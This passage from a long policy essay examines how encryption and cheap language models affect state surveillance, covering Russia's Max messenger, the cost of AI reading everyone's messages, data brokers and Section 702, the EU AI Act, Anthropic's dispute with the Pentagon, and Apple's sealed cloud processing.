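This resembles GCHQ's silent participant, except that GCHQ's version required a warrant and outside experts could examine its design. InterSecLab took nine weeks to find out what VK could do, and its findings don't show how often VK does it or on whose orders. VK denies that anyone could use Max to track people.

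Max can also collect metadata. In late September 2026, VK added a clause to its privacy policy covering users' interactions with channels, including when they subscribe and unsubscribe (The Moscow Times, *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян*, 2026). In Belarus, police had to search people's phones for that information.

How well the policy has worked depends on whose figures one believes. By September 2026, 89 million people had registered for Max. A regional official quoted in Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026) said this was clearly a result of the restrictions, though he added that so many people would not use a really inconvenient app. CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026) gives estimates by the analysts Digital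 Budget of how many people used the foreign apps on Android at least once a month:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 82 million | 57.9 million |
| Telegram | 91 million | 114 million |

Antipov (2026), in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, had reported in June that both audiences had fallen by almost half, so the sources conflict on whether Telegram grew or shrank. Both show that WhatsApp lost many users, which matters more for privacy. If Digital Budget is right, blocking drove about 24 million users from WhatsApp, which is end-to-end encrypted, and the main foreign app to gain users was Telegram, whose operator can read ordinary chats.

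Many Russians now use several apps. Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026) describes Irina, a 41-year-old interior designer, who turns on a VPN to reach friends abroad on WhatsApp. She turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website blocks VPN users. She also keeps Max on a second phone for clients. She called all this "a huge pain in the backside".

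Even so, Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. The Beijing students were much less interested in a free tool. The most likely reason is that Russians were losing something they already used every day. Chen and Yang cite a similar episode in China, where the sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014 led many people to get circumvention tools and then to visit other blocked sites for the first time.

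Morozov argued that a dictator could censor each person differently and so avoid harming the economy. End-to-end encryption makes that harder, because a state that can't see which conversations are political has to tolerate all of them or block the app for everyone. In Russia the crackdown disrupted banking, transport and online shopping. President Putin's approval rating in a state poll fell from 75.1 percent in February to 65.6 percent in April. Reuters reports that the restrictions are widely believed to have contributed, along with rising prices, taxes and weariness with the war. By June the rating had recovered slightly, and the government had kept the blocks in place despite the disruption.

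### Criminals and armed groups

Encryption protects dissidents by making them hard to tell apart from everyone else, and it does the same for people whom almost any government would want to stop. EncroChat's customers included drug gangs and people planning murders. In 2016 a recruiter for Islamic State used Telegram to direct attackers in France from abroad. Kaye pointed out that governments often propose restrictions after attacks even when nobody has alleged that the attackers used encryption. That is a good reason to distrust hurried laws, but it doesn't address the attacks in which encryption was used.

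Some evidence on whether better communications help armed groups comes from studies of ordinary mobile phones. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann studied the spread of phone coverage in Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found that insurgent violence fell when an area gained coverage. Phones could help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but they also let residents report insurgents without being seen at a police station, and let the authorities intercept calls and locate callers. In Africa, however, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more organised violence in areas with coverage. The effect probably depends on whether the authorities can use the information and whether residents want to help them.

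End-to-end encryption would weaken one of the advantages that phones gave the authorities in Iraq, because they could no longer listen to calls, though they could still locate a phone from the network's records. Residents could still send tips, perhaps more safely, since insurgents with a source inside the phone company could not read a message telling the police where a bomb was buried.

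## What AI adds to state surveillance

End-to-end encryption protects only what people send through it, and states already hold a great deal of unencrypted text and speech. For a long time, they struggled to get through it all. Someone at the KGB had to listen to each hidden microphone, and an agency that stored millions of emails could read only a tiny share of them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that reading.

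*AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) explains the change by comparing two jobs for a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy reports what they said. Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying stayed expensive because a person had to listen to the recordings and work out what mattered. Schneier had predicted in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, that AI would make mass spying possible too.

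Police could already search email for a word such as "opposition", but that search returns messages about chess, where the word is a technical term, and misses anyone who writes "see you all at the square on Saturday". A language model can look for people who plan to attend a protest, whatever words they use. Schneier adds that it could map an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then everyone those people pass the instructions on to. If the state has kept old messages, it can search them in the same way.

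The online magazine The Argument points out that AI can infer a lot from very little information, for example by working out where someone took a photo. Phone location records that show someone visiting a cancer clinic and then a lawyer's office may reveal as much as a conversation would.

### What it costs to read everything

Suppose 100 million people each write 1,000 words a day that the state can read, for a total of 100 billion words. Someone who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours can read 96,000 words, so the state would need slightly more than a million full-time readers working every day to read everything.

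Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, did not have that many staff relative to the country's population. By 1988 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files. East Germany had about 16.7 million people, so there was roughly one employee for every 180 people, or one for every 60 if collaborators are included. With the same proportion of employees, a country of 100 million would have about 545,000, who could read about half of each day's text if they did nothing else.

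A cheap language model could read all of it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, gives the price of Anthropic's smallest current model as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same. A token is a word or part of one, and three English words usually make about four tokens. Willison found that the new model splits text into about 1.25 times as many tokens as the one it replaced, so 100 billion words would come to about 167 billion tokens. Users also pay for the model's reasoning, which they cannot turn off. The bill below allows 500 tokens of reasoning and a 30-word note for each person:

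| | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | 167 billion | $16,700 |
| Reasoning about it | 50 billion | $25,000 |
| Writing the notes | 5 billion | $2,500 |
| Total | 222 billion | about $44,000 |

This comes to about 16 cents per person per year. A million human readers on $100 a day would cost over 2,000 times as much. Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to take notice when a technique cut the cost of surveillance tenfold, and this reduction is larger than three successive tenfold cuts. Much of it is recent. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reported the drop in October. After adjusting for the extra tokens the new model uses, reading the same text costs about an eighth of what it did with the previous model.

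The example leaves out the expense of obtaining the text, transcribing recorded calls, and having people check for a cheap model's mistakes. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the state would need about 2,100 officers for these checks alone. The state would still have to choose whom to investigate, but it could have the model read everyone's messages.

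A surveillance system run by a few thousand officers has fewer potential whistleblowers like Edward Snowden than one that needs a million people to read messages. AI could therefore make abuse both cheaper and harder to detect, unless the system keeps records that outsiders can inspect.

### Data for sale

Stronger encryption would do little to protect most of the material that AI can analyse. A phone company has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, a bank has to know what its customer paid for, and a street camera films whoever walks past.

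In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of somebody's location records from a phone company. But an agency can buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. Critics call this practice of buying data that the government would need a warrant to demand the commercial data loophole. A typical record might reach the government like this:

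1. A weather app asks to use the phone's location, and the owner agrees.
2. When the app has space for an advertisement, it sends the phone's advertising number and location to an exchange, where companies bid to fill the space.
3. A company that loses the auction may keep the data anyway and sell it to a broker.
4. The broker combines it with billions of other records and sells the government access to a searchable database.

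The records contain the advertising number instead of a name, but this gives little protection. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 percent of them. A phone that is at one address at night and another during the working day is usually easy to connect with a name.

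Agencies argue that the Constitution limits what they may compel, and that they are only buying data that any advertiser can buy. It would be strange if a foreign intelligence service could buy the movements of American soldiers while the FBI could not, but that is at least as good a reason to restrict sales to everyone. Agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, and someone who shared their location with a weather app did not knowingly agree to share it with the police. When agencies can buy this data, citizens' protection depends on whether a broker is willing to sell it.

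The purchases are well documented. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its analysts had searched purchased location data for Americans' movements without warrants in five investigations over two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in letters published in 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections. There is less public evidence of how defence agencies use language models with such data. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that access to commercial models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans, but this warning is not evidence that it has done so.

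Immigration agencies have gone further in public. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies, including ICE, had broken privacy rules when using location data they had bought. One employee used it to track colleagues. ICE paid for a new phone-tracking tool in 2025. It also paid the software company Palantir about $30 million to build a system for finding and tracking people it wants to deport, and gave agents an app that identifies people from a photo of their face. Meanwhile, the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas. Those posts were mostly public, but officials had never had enough staff to check tens of thousands of accounts for political opinions.

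Local police can afford these tools too. In 2022 the Associated Press and the EFF reported that some departments had bought Fog Reveal, a phone-location service, for as little as $7,500 a year. Cameras that read number plates have helped police find stolen cars and missing people. In May 2025 a Texas officer also searched a network of more than 83,000 of them, across many states, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Securus, which runs telephone services for American prisons, trained a model on years of prisoners' calls and began testing whether it could detect crimes being planned. Prisoners know that their calls are recorded, and some do order crimes by phone. But the recordings also include their relatives and friends, and a model can be run on every call, where guards used to sample a few.

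### Section 702 after its lapse

Besides buying data, the government has used Section 702, the law behind PRISM, to compel American companies to hand over foreigners' messages. Congress allowed the law to lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until their original expiry dates, and that the secret surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

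After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the number of targets in 2025 at 349,823. No court could carefully examine that many applications a year, so the agencies would have to target far fewer people.

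The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702, according to NPR. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, argued in a fact sheet that all three branches of government oversee the programme so closely that they would almost certainly discover any abuse. But Wyden (2026) told members of Congress in April that a secret court opinion from the previous month had found "major compliance problems". Both could be right, since a court that finds problems is doing the oversight Himes described, but the public can't judge how serious the problems were until the opinion is released.

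The most disputed question is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans, who appear there because they wrote to a foreign target. The FBI has sharply reduced these searches. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* counts 119,383 searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office said the number had "slightly increased" in 2025, although the increase was about a third.

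AI may make that count less useful. The count records searches for a particular American, for instance by name or email address. If an analyst asks a model to summarise what people are saying about a protest movement, the summary may describe several Americans nobody searched for. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans in foreign surveillance, and such summaries seem a likely way for that to happen.

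Some court rulings already treat reading data as a separate step from collecting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court held in 2019 that a search of Section 702 data needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, and a district judge ruled in 2025 that searching the data for an American requires a warrant. The judge compared the data to a phone that police have lawfully seized but still need a warrant to search. The surveillance court has taken a different view, so the question remains open.

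In early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the law's future. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) described a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably want reforms, took office. Opponents wanted a warrant rule first. Such a rule would help Americans but change nothing for the foreigners the programme targets.

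### Assistants that read the screen

AI also creates new ways to reach end-to-end encrypted messages. An assistant that summarises a chat, drafts a reply or finds the restaurant a friend mentioned has to read the messages after the phone has decrypted them. Users want such an assistant, unlike a client-side scanner, but it needs much wider access than a scanner does.

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saved pictures of the screen every few seconds so that users could search their past activity. Security researchers soon found that an early version kept the extracted text in an unencrypted database, where an intruder could copy months of it. Microsoft postponed the feature and released it a year later with encryption, only for users who chose to turn it on. Signal did not want to rely on that choice, so it blacked out its chats in the saved pictures by using a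 Windows setting designed to stop people from copying films.

How much an assistant exposes depends largely on where it runs:

| Where the assistant reads the messages | What police could get from the company |
|---|---|
| On the phone | Nothing, though someone who unlocks the phone may find saved text or summaries |
| On sealed servers that staff cannot look into and that delete the text | Nothing, if the design works as described |
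| On ordinary servers | Whatever the company keeps |

Apple and WhatsApp have both built sealed servers of this kind for some AI features. These are a serious attempt to solve the problem, but users can't easily check them, and a government that can order a company to keep access to backups might also order it to change the servers. If one member of a group chat lets an assistant on ordinary servers read the messages, the other members lose their protection without having consented and may never know. Backups create the same risk, but an assistant can also sort the messages by topic.

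### Chatbot logs

Encryption protects conversations with a chatbot even less, because the recipient is the company's computer. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and legal trouble, often more frankly than they would write to a friend, and the company usually stores the conversation.

Police have begun to ask for these records. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported what seems to be the first known American warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. Investigators suspected him of running child-abuse websites, and he had described the prompts to an undercover agent. It is hard to object to such a narrow request about a grave crime. But police have also made Google identify everyone who searched for a certain address before a crime. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court allowed evidence from one such order in a case about a fire that killed five people. A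 similar order could require a chatbot company to identify everyone who had discussed a particular subject, and a model could find them even if they had all phrased it differently.

Deleting a conversation may not protect it. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted to search them for evidence in a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. The company also said in 2025 that its reviewers might tell the police about a user who seemed about to hurt someone. Users could avoid much of this by running a model on their own computers. This has become easier, but most people probably won't bother, just as most didn't bother with PGP.

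### Does AI help autocrats?

The best study of AI and protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news data on about 9,300 episodes of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest. It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The economists therefore used variation in the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than elsewhere.

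This is good evidence that facial recognition discourages protest, although the economists could not directly estimate how much unrest it had prevented. News reports miss some protests, and a contract does not show how police used the cameras. The study's clearest figure is that companies produced about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before. Repression thus helped pay for better technology, which the companies could also export.

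*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that people exaggerate what AI surveillance can do. A government that uses AI to predict who is dangerous must decide how suspicious a person has to look before it acts. If the threshold is low, it punishes and angers innocent people, and if it is high, it misses real opponents. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system is 99 percent accurate. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Scanning for rare images produces many false alarms for the same reason.

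They argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but better accuracy can. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms. Checking the flagged people again would also be cheap. At the price above, a model could read a year of each person's messages for about six cents, so checking all 10,000 people would cost about $600. The second check would repeat some of the first one's mistakes, but it would remove many false alarms before an officer knocked on a door.

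Their other arguments are stronger. People change their slang, leave their phones at home and wear masks, so a model trained on last year's dissidents may miss current ones. Local officials also distort the data to look competent to their superiors. And a dictator has no reliable way to measure the system's errors when frightened citizens all claim to be loyal.

The cases that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe are mixed. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That was deliberate misuse of a fairly simple app, so it is weak evidence about whether AI makes errors. Protests later that year helped end China's lockdowns, but so did economic strain. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop them from going out uncovered or prevent the huge uprising of January 2026. The regime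 survived by shooting people, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran's experience is strong evidence that cameras cannot replace soldiers once millions of people are in the streets, but it does not show how many smaller protests the cameras prevented.

The two accounts are compatible, because Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects, as facial recognition does after a protest. Predicting who will protest next is much harder. But both studies mostly concern systems older than today's language models, which can read what people say to one another and don't have to guess from their movements.

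### Citizens with the same tools

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the state to have the advantage at first and citizens to catch up as they learn how the systems work and get tools of their own. This view has some merit, because a journalist can use a model at the same price as a government. At $0.10 per million tokens, a local newspaper could have a model read 100,000 pages of council records for less than $10, a job that would once have taken a reporter a year or more. AI can also translate a foreign news site, explain a court summons to someone who cannot afford a lawyer, and help volunteers find flaws in the software that dissidents use.

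However, the state has data that citizens lack. Nobody outside the government can search Section 702 messages, and a local newspaper usually can't afford a broker's database or demand an official's phone records. The state also has the power to act on what it finds. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, Colin Cheung built a tool that used facial recognition to identify police officers who had hidden their badges. The police arrested him, and he said they tried to unlock his phone by holding it up to his face.

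Encryption favours people who have messages to protect. AI lets everyone read more with less effort, which most helps those who have the most material to read and the power to act on it. Citizens benefit most where the law requires officials to publish what they do, because AI can't analyse records that are withheld. ICE, for example, withheld pages when journalists sued for its spyware records.

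## Ways to govern AI surveillance, tested against the encryption record

People who propose limits on AI often look to encryption for lessons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls encryption a "cautionary tale", citing the lost sales and lasting security weaknesses that export controls caused, including a flaw that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio system that emergency services use.

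Vermeer's two main lessons were that governments find software and knowledge much harder to control than physical things such as uranium, and that controls fail once government and industry stop agreeing on their purpose. His study covers only generative AI and does not discuss state surveillance. He asked how a government can restrict a technology that private companies and individuals want, whereas with AI surveillance the government uses the technology and the public needs a way to restrict it.

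This makes the first lesson less discouraging. No state can stop people from copying a program, but a legislature can refuse to fund its own police force's surveillance contract, and a judge can throw out the evidence it produces. Law also restrained the American government in the 1990s, which could not make the Clipper chip compulsory without a new act of Congress.

But citizens also lose their best defence, which was to run their own encryption. Anyone who distrusted Clipper could protect their messages with PGP instead. AI surveillance runs on the state's computers and uses data from phone companies, banks and street cameras, and people can't install an app that removes their faces from a camera's recording.

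Industry's financial incentives have also changed. Key escrow failed largely because companies wanted to sell encryption that foreign customers would trust. Data brokers and surveillance contractors earn more when the state watches more people, so citizens can't count on industry to oppose AI surveillance as it opposed key escrow.

### Limits on buying and searching data

The most direct remedy is a law that defines what agencies may buy and search. The fullest American proposal is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which two Republicans and two Democrats led in the House and Senate that March. It would renew Section 702, the law behind PRISM, for four years, but would generally require officials to get a warrant or a similar court order before reading what a search turns up about an American or anyone in the United States. The exceptions cover emergencies that threaten death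 or serious injury, searches the person has consented to, and defence against cyberattacks.

The bill defines a search as the use of terms to retrieve information, "whether conducted through manual or automated means", so an agency could not avoid the warrant rule by giving the job to a language model. The rule would also apply when a significant purpose of the search is to find information about Americans, even if nobody types an American's name. This would close much of the gap that appears when an analyst asks a model to summarise a protest movement. But if the analyst says she only wanted to know about the movement's foreign donors, and the summary describes six Americans, the agency could argue that she needed no warrant. An inspector could test that claim only if the agency had kept her prompts and the model's answers.

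A second part of the bill addresses the commercial data loophole. If the FBI wanted a broker's location records, the rules would work like this:

1. The FBI could not buy the records, even if they carried an advertising number instead of a name, because the bill covers anonymised data that someone could link to a person.
2. It could not get them from another agency that had bought them. The other agency would have to attest that it had not obtained the data in a way forbidden to the FBI.
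3. If the FBI discovered later that it held such records, it would have to destroy them.
4. Prosecutors could not use the records, or anything the FBI learned from them, as evidence.

Data that people have knowingly made public is exempt, but location and biometric data are not. According to *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, federal police would also need a warrant for people's web browsing, search and chatbot records.

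State and local police could continue buying data and would only have to publish each year what they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered. This would make the purchases visible, but a sheriff could still pay for a phone-location service. An agency could also still use a model to read public social media posts, as the State Department has done with those of foreign students.

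The case for the bill is that people used to be protected from mass surveillance because it was expensive, and the law should now protect them instead. Brown (2026), a co-founder of Black Voters Matter, recalled in the opinion article *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that the FBI watched Martin Luther King's movement with agents in parked cars and informants at meetings. Brown argued that AI can now connect data from cameras, number-plate readers and data brokers in seconds.

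The intelligence agencies have a serious objection to the warrant rule. Officials often search at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause. If an American's address turns up in a foreign spy's messages, the FBI may not know whether that person is a target, a victim or an accomplice. It could ask a likely victim for consent but hardly a possible accomplice, and without the search it might never find enough evidence for a warrant. In November 2026 three senior officials wrote to Congress that a delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger lives, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Their warning is a reason to renew the law, but it is little evidence that a warrant rule would do the same harm. The FBI now makes few enough searches for Americans that courts could probably review them.

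The encryption record suggests that when one method of surveillance is blocked, agencies turn to others. After the government lost the fight over key escrow, the NSA secretly weakened products, and after companies encrypted their traffic, agencies relied more on data that others could still read. The bill would bar indirect purchases as well as direct ones, apparently in anticipation of such a shift. Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December. *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) proposes a broader change, extending the 1974 law on federal records and adding independent oversight.

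### Bans on particular uses

A warrant rule permits a practice case by case, whereas a ban removes it even where a judge might have agreed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses of AI, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet or security cameras. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. They also may not use live face recognition in public places, except to:

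- search for particular missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in a serious crime on the Act's list, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

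Police have good reasons to want more live face recognition than the EU law allows. In July 2025 London's Metropolitan Police, which that law does not cover, said the technology had led to more than 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. One of those arrested was a convicted sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order. A blanket ban would have prevented arrests like that one, and the EU law's exceptions would not cover many of the others.

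The Act is less strict about recorded footage. Police can search a database for a face from a recording, and they need no approval to first identify a suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime. Other searches for a suspect need approval within 48 hours. The approval rule was due to apply from August 2026 with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements to December 2027 at the latest. The Act treats identification after a short delay as live use, so that police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes, but it does not say how short the delay must be. Being identified the next day instead of on the spot makes little difference to a demonstrator.

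Hungary tested the ban in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law to prohibit the Budapest Pride march and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners said this violated the AI Act. That depended partly on whether the police system counted as live face recognition. A huge crowd marched in June anyway. The police later said they would not fine people for attending, and the size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more than the Act did.

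The encryption dispute shows that a ban's effect depends heavily on who defines its terms. Australia's statute defines the "systemic weakness" it forbids, while Canada's first bill left the definition to the government. The AI Act is closer to the Australian model, but it does not cover national security at all, and a government hostile to protest would probably use national security as its excuse for surveillance.

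The exceptions also require equipment. To find a kidnapped child by live face recognition, a city must already have suitable cameras and software, and the same system can search for anyone. In Athens, intruders used wiretapping functions that Vodafone could not properly audit. A city that relies on the exceptions should therefore log every search in a record that the police cannot alter.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

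Where the law does not yet adequately limit AI surveillance, an AI supplier can set its own limits, as Anthropic tried to do when it supplied its Claude models to the American military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their version had fewer restrictions than the public one and could be used to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive hacking. The contract terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept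 those two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work.

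Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the department had made two designations under different statutes, which is why two courts heard the dispute:

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Law the department used | A military procurement statute | A 2018 law on supply-chain security across the government |
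| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | Anthropic lost |
| Main reason | The government had punished the company for its speech | The department had enough support for finding a security risk |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a proper chance to respond. The department's risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic kept "backdoor access" to Claude after delivering it, whereas in the usual dispute companies fear the state's backdoor. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

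The Washington judges gave the department much more latitude. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for its conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The decision upholds restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

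Neither court decided who should control military AI. The Pentagon's position has a strong democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. If a supplier could decide which lawful operations to support, the country's defence would depend on a few executives' opinions, and another company's executives might use that power badly.

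The weakness is in the word "lawful", because an agency can lawfully buy records of the movements of millions of Americans from a broker, and a model can turn them into a profile of each person. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Much of the dispute over surveillance was therefore about a gap that Congress had left in the law. If Congress passed the reform bill, the two sides would have far less to disagree about.

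Anthropic's limits were also weaker than they sound. Judge Lin found that they were purely contractual, since the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. If an analyst had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a whistleblower or a newspaper. When Apple refused to open encrypted phones, it had already designed them so that it could not get in by itself.

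Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argued in a law firm's commentary, *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, that changing a safety feature for one powerful customer makes every user less safe. They applied this principle to Clipper, Apple's fight with the FBI and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It fits Apple's case but not Anthropic's rule on surveillance. If Anthropic had deleted that clause from the Pentagon's contract, other customers' conversations would have been as secure as before. The people at risk were those whose data the Pentagon might analyse, most of whom had no contract with Anthropic.

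A more useful precedent in Lee and colleagues' history is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google employees protested against it in 2018 and Google did not renew its contract, but the programme continued. Most of the industry had opposed key escrow, but when one AI company refuses alone, the government can turn to a competitor or run a freely available model that comes with no supervision.

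Congress and the courts should therefore make the final decision about surveillance, while companies should remain free to refuse a sale. Judge Lin protected part of that freedom when she wrote that the department could choose any supplier but could not punish one for its views. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence spending bill before Congress in July would have barred the government from labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. Such a rule would let a company warn the public about a use of its product without risking its business, but it would not give Anthropic a veto over the Pentagon.

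### Sealed processing of AI requests

Some AI systems can answer a question without letting the company that runs them see it. In theory, the neatest way is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. For example, a user who wants a server to add 5 and 7 could hide them by adding 100 to the first and 200 to the second, then send 105 and 207. The server returns 312, and she subtracts 300 to get 12. Real systems can multiply as well as add, which is enough for almost any calculation, but they need far more computing power than ordinary processing. Apple uses the method for small jobs, such as recognising a landmark in a photo.

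For larger jobs, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. The server does decrypt the request, but Apple designed it so that nobody can look inside while it works. A request goes through these steps:

1. The iPhone asks for proof of which software a server is running. A security chip in the server signs the answer.
2. The phone checks that this version appears in a public log, to which Apple can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them.
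3. If the version is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can open it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
4. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no tools that would let Apple's staff log in and read what it is processing.

The relay makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a compromised server, and the log makes it hard to change the software secretly. If a government ordered Apple to install a version that copied requests, Apple would have to list that version publicly, or the phones would not use it. This design is a large improvement on Dual_EC and GCHQ's silent-participant proposal, both of which depended on users not finding out.

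Users must still trust Apple to build the hardware as described and to write the phone software that does the checking. They also rely on outside researchers to examine each version of the server software. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of listing it, so a harmful one might run for weeks before a researcher saw it. Someone with physical access to a server may also find a way in. In October 2025 researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from sealed systems built on Intel and AMD processors. The attack was not on Apple's servers, but it suggests that "nobody can look inside" is too strong a promise for any machine that somebody else owns.

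Police can reasonably object that sealed servers also protect criminals. If OpenAI had deleted every ChatGPT request, police could not have used the warrant in the child-abuse case to identify the suspect. The reply, as with encrypted phones, is that investigators often have other evidence, and the undercover agent in that case did.

A government could also press Apple to withdraw sealed processing, as Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users, though people would at least notice that it was gone. Even where sealed processing remains available, it protects only what people choose to send to an assistant.

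### Surveillance that reveals only what is authorised

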